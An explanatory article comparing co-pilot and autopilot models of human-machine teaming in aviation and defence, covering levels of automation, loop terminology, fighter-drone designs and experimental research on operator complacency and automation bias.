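# Co-pilot and autopilot models of human-machine teaming in aviation and defence

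## What the co-pilot and autopilot comparison means

Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and automated systems so that each depends on what the other does. Aviation has worked this way for about a century, and armed forces are now extending it to drones, weapons and planning software. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide for the American and British militaries, defines teaming by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, a crew sends a drone into defended airspace under set rules, the drone classifies targets without further instruction, and its output changes what the crew does next. An artillery piece is only a tool, because its operator can predict what it will do. The guide also distinguishes teaming from full autonomy, in which people design and start a system, then play no further part.

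Builders and buyers of human-machine systems often say that the machine should be a co-pilot, not an autopilot. This is a claim about how people and machines should divide work and authority, and it makes sense only if the reader knows what a co-pilot and an autopilot do in an aircraft.

### What an autopilot does

On 18 June 1914, 21-year-old Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss C-2 flying boat past a crowd in Paris with his hands in the air while a gyroscopic stabiliser controlled the aircraft. *Controlling Aircraft* (2024), a report from the engineering body SAE, treats the flight as the autopilot's public debut. A second man walked out onto the wing during the display, according to ESC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*, a US government newsletter. AOPA's *Autopilot*, an article from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, likens the original idea to cruise control in a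 car, since the device spares the pilot from having to hold a heading and an altitude for hours.

The principle of the autopilot has changed little. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a flight director, which calculates the manoeuvre, linked to servos, which move the control surfaces. If the pilot selects a heading of 270°, the flight director reads the present heading and bank, works out which way to turn and sets a bank angle, usually 30° or less. The servos then carry out the turn. Other modes hold an altitude, keep a set rate of climb or follow a route of programmed waypoints.

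Nothing in this process checks whether the goal makes sense. In heading mode, the autopilot holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation", as the FAA puts it, regardless of the route in the navigation computer. If the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. If the pilot pushes on the controls while altitude hold is engaged, the autopilot will trim the aircraft against the push. Some aircraft have flight envelope protection, software that warns against, resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, but it does not check whether a heading leads to the intended destination.

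The pilot therefore still has a good deal to do. According to the same chapter, pilots should specify the track, confirm on the panel that the intended mode has engaged, watch that the aircraft follows the track, and be ready to fly by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it carry them out and intervenes when needed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a study for the US military, traces the term to research on factory workers in the 1930s.

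### What a co-pilot does

A co-pilot is a second qualified pilot who ranks below the captain. At any moment one of them is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, and either person can take either role, whatever their rank. The comparison with machines goes wrong when people confuse rank with role. Twin & Turbine (2019), a trade magazine, describes captains with airline backgrounds who swap roles with their co-pilots from one leg to the next. Its columnist adds that the monitoring pilot is usually the busier one in a business jet.

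Airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular on cockpit procedures, preferred "pilot monitoring" because crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience indicated that monitoring was important. Under its successor, *AC 120-71B* (2017), the pilot flying manages the flight path and stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring monitors the aircraft's state and air traffic control instructions, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. To exchange roles, one pilot assigns control aloud and the other accepts it aloud.

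The circular uses an approach to land as an example. The monitoring pilot sees on the instruments that the aircraft is slightly above the proper descent path and calls "1-dot high". The flying pilot answers "correcting" and returns the aircraft to the path. If two successive challenges get no response and safety requires it, the monitoring pilot takes the controls, announces the takeover and abandons the landing. This allows a junior officer to take control from a captain who is incapacitated without obvious signs, or who is not correcting the error.

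Crews also check the goal itself. An FAA circular advises that one crew member program the navigation computer and another independently confirm the entries. It also asks the monitoring pilot to consider that the displays may be wrong and to look for other evidence. A second human is therefore there partly to catch bad instructions, which an autopilot would carry out. But crews may not do this reliably. The circular cites studies that found inadequate monitoring, as well as operators' manuals that defined the two roles poorly.

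### Four questions

An autopilot differs from a co-pilot in who sets the goal, who acts, who checks whom, and who is accountable for the result.

A pilot using an autopilot sets the goal, lets the machine act on it, and checks the machine. Two pilots share the goal, take turns acting on it, and check each other. The pilot in command remains responsible whether the autopilot is engaged or the first officer has the controls. The US rule on the *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, makes that person "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it.

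A pilot can be responsible for an aircraft while a computer flies it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot is to stay "out of the loop" and closely monitor the launch, but is still responsible for the aircraft. This case is a problem for the argument that a person must be in control *because* a person is responsible, since taking the stick during the launch would be irresponsible.

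### Two machines called "co-pilot"

Engineers have used the word "co-pilot" for two quite different designs. In one, the human flies while the machine interprets the situation and recommends what to do. In the other, the machine flies while the human supervises.

The advisory model came first. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a "Pilot's Associate" one of the applications of its Strategic Computing programme, on which work began in 1983. Good Science Project, in a history of the programme, describes the aim as helping aircraft commanders with all cockpit decisions. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems (programs that apply stored specialist knowledge) that would improve the pilot's grasp of the situation. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), DARPA and the US Air Force ran the project from 1986 to 1992, and the system was to analyse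 the aircraft and its surroundings and give the pilot tactical recommendations in real time. The 1987 description also includes help with aircraft control, so even this early design did not strictly separate advising from controlling.

A later DARPA project, ALIAS, moved from one meaning towards the other but was still called a co-pilot. It is a kit that adds automation to existing aircraft. TimesLIVE's *DARPA tests robot co-pilot ALIAS* (2015) describes a version under development at the company Aurora that would recognise an engine failure and show the pilot the relevant information and a list of steps. Eventually it would also monitor the cockpit through cameras and sensors and alert the pilots to their mistakes. DARPA (2018) later announced plans to fit ALIAS to a Black Hawk helicopter. The programme manager called the capability "really like a co-pilot", and the abilities he had in mind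 included flying routes and carrying out emergency procedures.

| | Aircraft autopilot | Human co-pilot | Machine that advises | Machine that flies under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The pilot, setting by setting | Both pilots, with the captain deciding | The pilot | The pilot, in broader terms such as a route or task |
| Who acts? | The machine | Either pilot, in turn | The pilot | The machine |
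| Who checks whom? | The pilot checks the machine | Each pilot checks the other | The pilot checks the advice; some designs also check the pilot | The pilot checks the machine |
| Who answers for the result? | The pilot in command | The pilot in command | The pilot in command | The pilot in command |

The last column is close to the first. A machine that flies whole routes under a pilot's supervision does far more than Sperry's stabiliser did, but the human still has to set it, watch it and step in. Calling it a co-pilot reflects the wider range of tasks it performs. To resemble a human co-pilot, a machine would also have to check the pilot, as the 2015 plan for ALIAS proposed. Many real systems use different designs for different tasks, and engineers have devised scales of automation to grade these combinations.

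### How the slogan reached office software

Microsoft made the contrast a slogan for AI in general in 2023. At the company's March event that year, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "we're moving from autopilot to copilot" (transcript, Microsoft, *The Future of Work With AI*, 2023). By "autopilot" he meant the AI already behind search and social media, which shaped what people watched and bought, often without their noticing. He called such feeds "black boxes" in a CNBC interview quoted in Synthedia's *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot*. In Microsoft's launch announcement (2023), he said the new products would give people "more agency". A companion article from Microsoft drew the economic conclusion that this kind of AI augments human abilities and is no substitute for them.

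"Autopilot" is an odd term for a social media feed, because users have less control over the feed's goal than pilots have over that of any aircraft autopilot. A pilot chooses the heading, sees the active mode on the panel and can switch the autopilot off. With a feed, the company decides what to optimise, and the user may not realise that a system is at work.

Nadella explained the design more fully in a December 2023 NPR interview, carried by Michigan Public (2023). He said Microsoft had decided to think of the product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot", with the human in control. In the version published by WFDD, another public radio station, he also says people should treat any code, text or image the system generates as a first draft, and adds, "Humans have to do their job too." This advice is sensible, but it reverses the cockpit roles, because the machine produces the work and the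 person becomes the pilot monitoring, who looks for mistakes. Human control then depends on how well people monitor, and the FAA has documented weaknesses in monitoring among trained professionals.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to describing AI as a teammate, an idea related to the co-pilot metaphor. He doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the description and expects users to be misled or disappointed, so he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves the person. The National Academies committee grants that his argument has merit but keeps the team metaphor because it directs designers to what effective teammates must do, which is communicate, back each other up and adapt to changing demands. The committee concedes that present systems fall well short of this, and it denies that calling a machine a teammate gives it equal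 authority. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the committee is setting a target for research while Shneiderman is worried about what a label leads users to expect. His concern is more pressing for products already on sale.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policymakers usually discuss human control in terms of the "loop" instead, meaning the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

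A *human in the loop* has to approve an action before the machine can take it. For example, a banking app may prepare a payment but send it only after the customer confirms. A *human on the loop* watches a machine that acts unless the person steps in. With adaptive cruise control, the car brakes and accelerates with the traffic, and the driver can override it at any time. A pilot is in the loop when the machine acts as an adviser, and on the loop when the machine flies under the pilot's supervision.

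The third term, *human in command*, comes from the European Union. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the wording of the 2019 ethics guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which describe it as the capability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use the system at all and being able to override it. For example, a head teacher is in command of essay-marking software if she decides whether the school uses it and for which classes, and can overrule a mark or withdraw the program, even though she never sees most of the marks. A human can be in command under either of the other arrangements, because the term concerns the use of the system as a whole rather than each action.

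The expert group defined "in the loop" and "on the loop" more loosely than most writers on weapons and aircraft do. For the group, "in the loop" meant that a person *can* intervene in every decision cycle, which it said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" meant that a person intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. Two officials can therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop when one means a system that waits for permission and the other means a system that only allows interruption.

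Kahn goes further and argues that the phrase creates a false sense of security, since putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. The person may check the system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, which is called automation complacency. The person may also follow automated advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, instead of checking available evidence, which is called automation bias. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the US Army project officer Thom Hawkins observes that soldiers who reject a system outright leave the army with equipment that it paid for and nobody uses, while those who accept it wholesale lose the ability or the inclination to question it. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do in the situation at hand. For example, a pilot's trust is roughly calibrated if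 they rely on the autopilot to hold a heading of 270° but still check the chart to see where that heading leads.

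## How the work is divided between person and machine

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. It included a short list of what people and machines each do better. On Fitts's list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, doing several things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. Designers concluded that each function should go to whichever does it better. For example, a machine should hold the altitude for eight hours, while a person should decide whether to fly round a storm.

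The comparison dates quickly, as Fitts expected when he limited it to the machines of his day. Software now recognises many patterns that only people could recognise in 1951. A deeper problem is the rule's assumption that a designer can move a function between person and machine without changing anything else. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, object that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. When an autopilot takes over holding the altitude, the pilot has the new job of checking that it does so. The list also has no place for shared functions, where the machine proposes something and the person approves it.

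### Ten levels

Sheridan's *Automation* defines automation broadly enough to include anything machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. Nearly every aircraft is automated by that definition, so it is more useful to ask how automated an aircraft is. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints the best-known version of the scale in order to criticize it. This section applies the scale to a computer that helps a pilot choose an airport to divert to.

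| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the pilot finds the airport and flies there |
| 2 | Lists all the airports within range |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Suggests one and flies there if the pilot approves |
| 6 | Gives the pilot a limited time to veto its choice, then flies there |
| 7 | Flies there and then tells the pilot |
| 8 | Flies there and tells the pilot only if asked |
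| 9 | Flies there and tells the pilot only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the pilot |

The scale of automation levels fills the gap in Fitts's list because it shows how person and machine can share the same decision in different proportions. A human in the loop becomes a human on the loop between level 5, where the machine acts only if the person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the person objects.

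Levels 7 to 9 of the scale differ only in what the machine tells the pilot. They do not indicate whether the pilot can still reverse the action. For example, a pilot can turn back from the wrong airport, but an air-defence crew cannot recall most missiles after firing them.

Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that they had been unproductive as a roadmap for development. Graded scales are still used. SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, has its own levels for AI.

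### Four stages instead of one

A car's satellite navigation unit automates some tasks more than others. It finds the car's position and works out the traffic without help, suggests a route that the driver may ignore, and does none of the steering. A single number for its average level of automation would describe the unit poorly, because it would not match any of these tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. They rate the automation of each stage separately, from low to high, so a system has four ratings instead of one overall level. A satnav, for example, rates high on gathering and analysing, medium on choosing, and zero on acting.

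They meant the grid as a tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer proposes a profile, then asks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening), vigilance and skills. If the profile passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. This deals with the objection to Fitts, because the main test of a design is now its effect on the person's remaining work.

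Later researchers combined the two ratings into a *degree of automation*, based on which stages of a task the machine handles and how independently it handles them. A higher degree tends to improve performance while everything works but worsen it when the person has to take over.

### Is control a fixed sum?

Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes control look like a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever the machine gains. He says his own earlier textbooks made this mistake too. He also thinks the four-stage model repeats it, because full automation still looks like the goal. This last criticism seems unfair, because the model's stated purpose is deciding how far to automate each function.

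His alternative puts human control and automation on separate axes, and either can be high or low. Surgical robots are high on both, since they let a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Piano playing and cycling have high human control and little automation, which people want because the point is to master the skill. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes have high automation and little human control, because they must act before anyone could intervene. Simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps are low on both, as are land mines.

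Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for high levels of both human control and automation, but he warns against an excess of either. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor, and the manual did not mention it. Excessive human control can also kill people, so he approves of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars and systems that prevent train drivers from taking curves too fast.

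Later writers have sometimes made the scheme stricter than Shneiderman did. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high autonomy with low human control as a fault, and gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts. Shneiderman puts pacemakers in the same category and accepts them there after careful design and extensive testing. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), which reflects his later view, advises designers of complex systems to let people decide how much control they want over each task. This is close to the task-by-task approach of the four-stage grid.

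Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, mostly like Shneiderman's conclusion but doubt that it is new. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the field's American professional society, welcomes his book but says the field had been making many of its points for 40 years. The reviewer takes the two axes to mean that designers should seek as much automation as the highest level of human supervisory control allows, which would make the favoured corner a well-executed form of supervisory control. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming likewise thinks that people misread the ten levels when they took them to imply a conflict between human and machine control.

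The committee is right about the theory, but Shneiderman has a point about how people used it. For one decision at one moment, control is close to a fixed sum. An air-defence battery, for example, either waits for approval before it fires or does not. Human control and automation can rise together only because the person controls something else, such as the goal, the limits or the off switch. In surgery, the surgeon chooses the cut while the robot steadies the blade. The two axes of Shneiderman's diagram do not show which of these things the person controls, so a manufacturer could cite an off switch that nobody has time to press as evidence of a high level of human control.

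A more demanding definition would help. The committee cites a NATO working group, which concluded that meaningful control requires a person to have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. MCAS badly fails the last requirement, because pilots could not predict the behaviour of software they did not know about.

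The requirement for time poses a problem for Shneiderman, who lists defensive weapons alongside airbags as systems that leave no time for human intervention. If that is right, people can control such a weapon only beforehand, when they design it, test it, set its limits and decide to switch it on. That makes them humans in command, but most people would take "high human control" to mean a good deal more.

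Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to another of his ideas, the slogan that designers should put "computers in the loop" around people instead of humans in the loop around computers. They argue that both versions reduce a complicated arrangement to a position on a loop, leaving out, among other things, how far the two parties' tasks overlap, when each contributes, and what information each has. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the software's opinion is in a different situation from one who reads it afterwards, even if both have the final say. Neither the two axes nor the ten levels would distinguish these doctors.

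### Divisions that move

In the arrangements described so far, the designer fixes the division of work in advance. *Adaptive automation* changes it during the task. For example, a system might take over navigation while a pilot deals with an engine fault and hand it back when things are calmer. This could keep the pilot practised and alert in quiet periods, but someone has to decide when to switch. If the machine decides, the pilot may be unsure who is doing what. Airline crews exchange control aloud to prevent this uncertainty. If the pilot decides, they have an extra task when they are already busy.

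Researchers do not yet know what should trigger a change in how tasks are divided between person and machine. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes STAR-SKY, a simulation built to gather evidence on how workload, fatigue, trust, doctrine and other factors should affect that division. The simulation has produced only initial data from a preliminary study.

In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the person or the machine can initiate an action or exchange. James Allen and colleagues described mixed initiative in 1999 as a strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time. They distinguished four grades, which *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) applies to an F-35 fighter and a "loyal wingman", a drone that flies with it. In the lowest grade, the drone reports important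 changes without being asked. In the second, it can also start an exchange to clarify something, such as the status of a target. In the third, it takes the initiative on predefined subtasks, for example by requesting authorisation for a strike. In the highest, pilot and drone have no fixed assignments and negotiate who does what.

In *coactive design*, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed, designers work out how the person and the machine will depend on each other before deciding what to automate. Each needs to observe the other's state, predict what the other will do, and direct the other's behaviour when necessary. Suppose a drone is about to turn towards an enemy radar. The pilot needs to see how much fuel the drone has, expect the turn, and be able to call it off. The drone needs to predict whether the pilot will cross its path. A designer may find that a very capable drone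 is useless because it gives no sign of its next move. Shneiderman, who objects to machine teammates, rejects coactive design by name, although a person also needs to observe, predict and direct a machine in order to control it.

### Comparing the designs for a fighter and its drone

Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compare levels of automation, mixed initiative and coactive design in one imagined mission, an attack on enemy air defences. They vary the complexity of the environment (the number of enemy radars, launchers and command posts) and its dynamics (how the number of incoming enemy fighters changes). The number of targets to hit and the number of friendly aircraft stay the same.

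Fixed levels are expected to work well when the enemy is simple and stable, because planners can divide the work between pilot and drone in advance. This becomes harder as the enemy's defences grow and change, and pilot and drone then need continual feedback. These conditions favour mixed initiative and, even more, coactive design. In a simple mission, that feedback takes effort and brings little benefit.

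They also observe that a pilot may depend on the drone more under fixed levels than under mixed initiative. Once the pilot has delegated a whole subtask, the drone has to finish it for the mission to succeed, and the pilot has to keep track of whether it does. Under mixed initiative, the drone can offer sensor data that the pilot is free to ignore.

The evidence for the comparison is thin, consisting of theory and workshops with military officers, and the results are described as preliminary. The ratings also fit the theory less closely than Stensrud and colleagues suggest. In an earlier version, *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (2023), fixed levels and mixed initiative both score "high" for coordination against complex defences, while coactive design scores only "medium" but has a lower cost. The 2024 version also changes the rating for fixed levels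 in simple conditions from "high" to "low", although its text still recommends them for those conditions. A simulator experiment, which the researchers propose, would provide better evidence than either set of ratings.

Relying on feedback is also difficult in practice, because aircraft near enemy radars may have to keep radio silence, and a silent drone can only do what someone programmed it to do before take-off. The designs that look best against a complicated enemy therefore need a radio link that the enemy may make too dangerous to use. This is a reason to consider combining the designs, as the researchers suggest. One way is to use a playbook of named manoeuvres agreed in advance, which lets a pilot change the plan with a short call and still know what the drone will do.

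### Four systems on the grid

The table gives rough ratings for four systems on the grid of Parasuraman and colleagues. The wingman ratings draw on a profile by Stensrud and colleagues, who keep the F-35 pilot in charge of target data and missile strikes because of the rules of engagement. The air-defence row describes a mode available on systems such as Patriot and Aegis.

| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
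|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading-hold autopilot | High, for a few readings such as heading and bank | Low: compares the actual heading with the selected one | None on where to go, high on how far to bank | High: moves the control surfaces |
| Advisory cockpit assistant | High: monitors the aircraft and its surroundings | High: diagnoses faults or threats | Medium: recommends, and the pilot decides | None |
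| Air-defence system in automatic mode | High: tracks objects by radar | High: sorts threats from other traffic | High: picks targets within limits set by the crew | High: fires unless an operator stops it |
| Drone wingman | High: its sensor data may be better than the fighter's | Medium: the fighter's systems check its target data | Low for missile strikes, higher for jamming | High for flying and jamming, but the pilot must clear any missile strike |

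If "autopilot" means a machine that acts while a person watches, the word covers both the heading-hold device and the air-defence system. These are alike in the last column but differ greatly in the middle, where the heading-hold device compares two numbers and the air-defence system classifies objects as threats. "Co-pilot" is just as imprecise, since it could mean the advisory assistant or the wingman, which differ most in the last column. Even a human co-pilot has no fixed place on the grid, because a co-pilot can be the pilot flying, who chooses and acts, or the pilot monitoring, who mostly gathers and analyses information.

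The rating also depends on how the assessor defines the task. The heading-hold autopilot does nearly all the work if the task is to hold 270°, but on a flight to Lisbon it does only the turning and the pilot does all the navigation. A salesman and a safety inspector could therefore honestly give the same device very different ratings.

The four ratings don't show whether the person does the work left to them. The air-defence system would get the same ratings if its operator stopped examining tracks. Schrills and Franke (2026) observe in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that models of this kind can describe a system's design but fall short in showing how that design affects people's behaviour.

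## Why operators stop checking reliable machines

An air-defence operator usually stops examining tracks gradually rather than by decision, and has a fair reason at each step. Suppose a new system sorts radar tracks into friendly, hostile and civilian, and the operator compares every result with the raw data. The system is good and makes no errors for a month, so each check takes a few seconds and finds nothing. The radio and the log also need attention, and the operator could use those seconds to get something done there. The operator starts to check only the tracks that look odd, and later only the ones that the system marks as doubtful. If the system then labels an airliner as hostile with high confidence, the operator does not compare that label with the raw data.

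Rare failures and the demands of other work are enough to make operators stop checking a machine, even if they are diligent and know it can fail. Greater reliability makes the problem worse in one way, because operators see fewer failures to remind them that failures happen.

### When a check is worth making

Checking less is often the right response to a good machine. A pilot who reworked every figure from the navigation computer by hand would have no time to look out of the window. A check is worth its cost when

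p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that one check prevents on average.

Suppose a check costs £2 of an operator's time and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs £10,000. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine's error rate exceeds 2 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.00025, or one error in 4,000 outputs. If the machine errs once in 10,000 outputs, each check costs £2 and prevents an average loss of 80p, so the operator is right to skip it. If it errs once in 1,000 outputs, skipping a check saves £2 but adds an average loss of £8. The operator is complacent only in the second case, in the sense of checking less than the real failure rate and the stakes warrant.

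It is hard for anyone, including the operators themselves, to tell these two operators apart. A machine that makes one error in 1,000 outputs has four times the highest error rate at which it could be left unchecked, yet an operator has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 outputs. Personal experience is therefore a poor guide to *p*, and the operator needs figures from testing or from everyone else who uses the machine.

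High stakes make this harder. If the loss is £10 million and the other numbers stay the same, checking is worthwhile even when only one output in four million is wrong, and most operators will never see an error that rare. The value of *d* also matters. Comparing two displays fed by the same faulty sensor catches nothing, so it is a waste of time however high the stakes. *c* includes whatever the person would otherwise have been doing, so it is higher for a glance during a busy approach than for the same glance in cruise.

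The rule leaves out one benefit of checking. A pilot who has been following the instruments knows the state of the aircraft if the autopilot suddenly disconnects, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009. Some checks that seem to take too much effort may be worth making for that reason.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that operators of automation become complacent. Forty people each flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

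For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, both groups detected failures very efficiently.

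The second result fits the story of the air-defence operator, since people watched well until they had something else to do. The first result fits less well, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, and by the rule they had the most reason to check. People seem to relax when a machine performs the same way for long enough, even if it performs badly, and to pay attention again when its performance changes. If so, designers cannot count on a mediocre system to keep its operators alert.

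The session also lasted only two hours, so the experiment showed how quickly complacency can set in among people new to a task, but not how far it goes in someone who has used the same machine for ten years.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

Professional pilots have long training in cross-checking their instruments, so they are a harder test of whether operators stop checking reliable machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. An engine caught fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other engine. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

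*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) gave the problem its standard description. The researchers put pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials, through simulated flights where they could make two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the pilot fails to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, the aircraft drifts from its assigned altitude, no warning sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. In a *commission error*, the pilot follows a wrong instruction or warning. Mosier and colleagues thought pilots made both errors because they used the automation's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

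Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots in the 1998 experiment that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because the researchers did not assign that attitude, and the pilots who had it may have differed in other ways too.

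### Do people check less because of the aid?

People also miss things without automation, so a high error rate alone does not show that the automation caused the errors. Linda Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment that tested whether automation causes errors. Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

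The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a false instruction about another six. Skitka had told the students who used the aid that it made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
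| Misses among the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions obeyed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the same events, so the aid did cause the misses. But it also improved the overall score. If all 100 events were equally serious, a buyer would be foolish to reject the aid because of the second row, but events in a cockpit are not equally serious. The bottom row also shows that the students and the aid did little to make up for each other's faults. The aid alone was right about 88 events in 100, and adding a student made almost no difference.

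The students may have been complacent or just economical. A student who obeyed a false instruction lost only a correct answer in an experiment, so *L* was small. But the students do not seem to have gained anything by checking less. They steered no better than the students without an aid and found the task just as difficult.

The effort of checking also doesn't explain which errors the students made. They had to keep scanning the screen to catch unannounced events, which happened about once in 11 minutes. They could catch a false instruction with one glance at the gauge or map the aid had just mentioned, and about one instruction in 16 was false. By the rule, students should have caught far more of the false instructions. But they obeyed 65% of the false instructions and missed 41% of the unannounced events. Saving effort is apparently not the only reason people obey an instruction to act.

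The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who believed that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Trust in the aid's accuracy seems to have mattered less than the belief that the aid was now responsible for the monitoring.

### A second person

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person helps. Of their 144 student participants, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the map and gauges, and also worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work.

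Adding a second person made no significant difference. On average, crews of both sizes missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. If two people had watched independently and each had missed about 31% of unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, or roughly 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size might have failed to detect a small benefit, but probably not one that large.

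The cost-of-checking rule gives one reason for the result. A second check is useful only for errors that the first one misses. In the earlier example, the first check catches 80% of errors and is worthwhile if the machine errs more than once in 4,000 outputs. A second check of the same quality is worthwhile only if the machine errs more than once in 800. A person who assumes the other is checking therefore has less reason to check. Psychologists call the wider tendency to make less effort in a group *social loafing*. Skitka's report cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

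These pairs were students who were new to the task and had no training in challenging each other. They lacked the callouts and rules for taking control that the FAA describes for airline crews. The result shows that adding a second person is not enough without such procedures, but it does not show that a trained second pilot is useless. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with professional two-pilot crews and found that automation bias persisted, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it could not measure what the second pilot added.

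### Experience and training

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Beginners and experts are prone to both problems. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and in Parasuraman and Manzey's view, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

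Other studies mostly support the claim that experts also rely too much on automation, but they disagree on whether experience reduces the problem or makes it worse. In the 1998 experiment, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong computer advice about mammograms in 2023, accuracy fell at every level of experience, but the least experienced were the most likely to follow the advice. The results may differ because veteran pilots have had longer to get used to automation that raises no alerts, while junior radiologists have less confidence in a reading that conflicts with the computer's.

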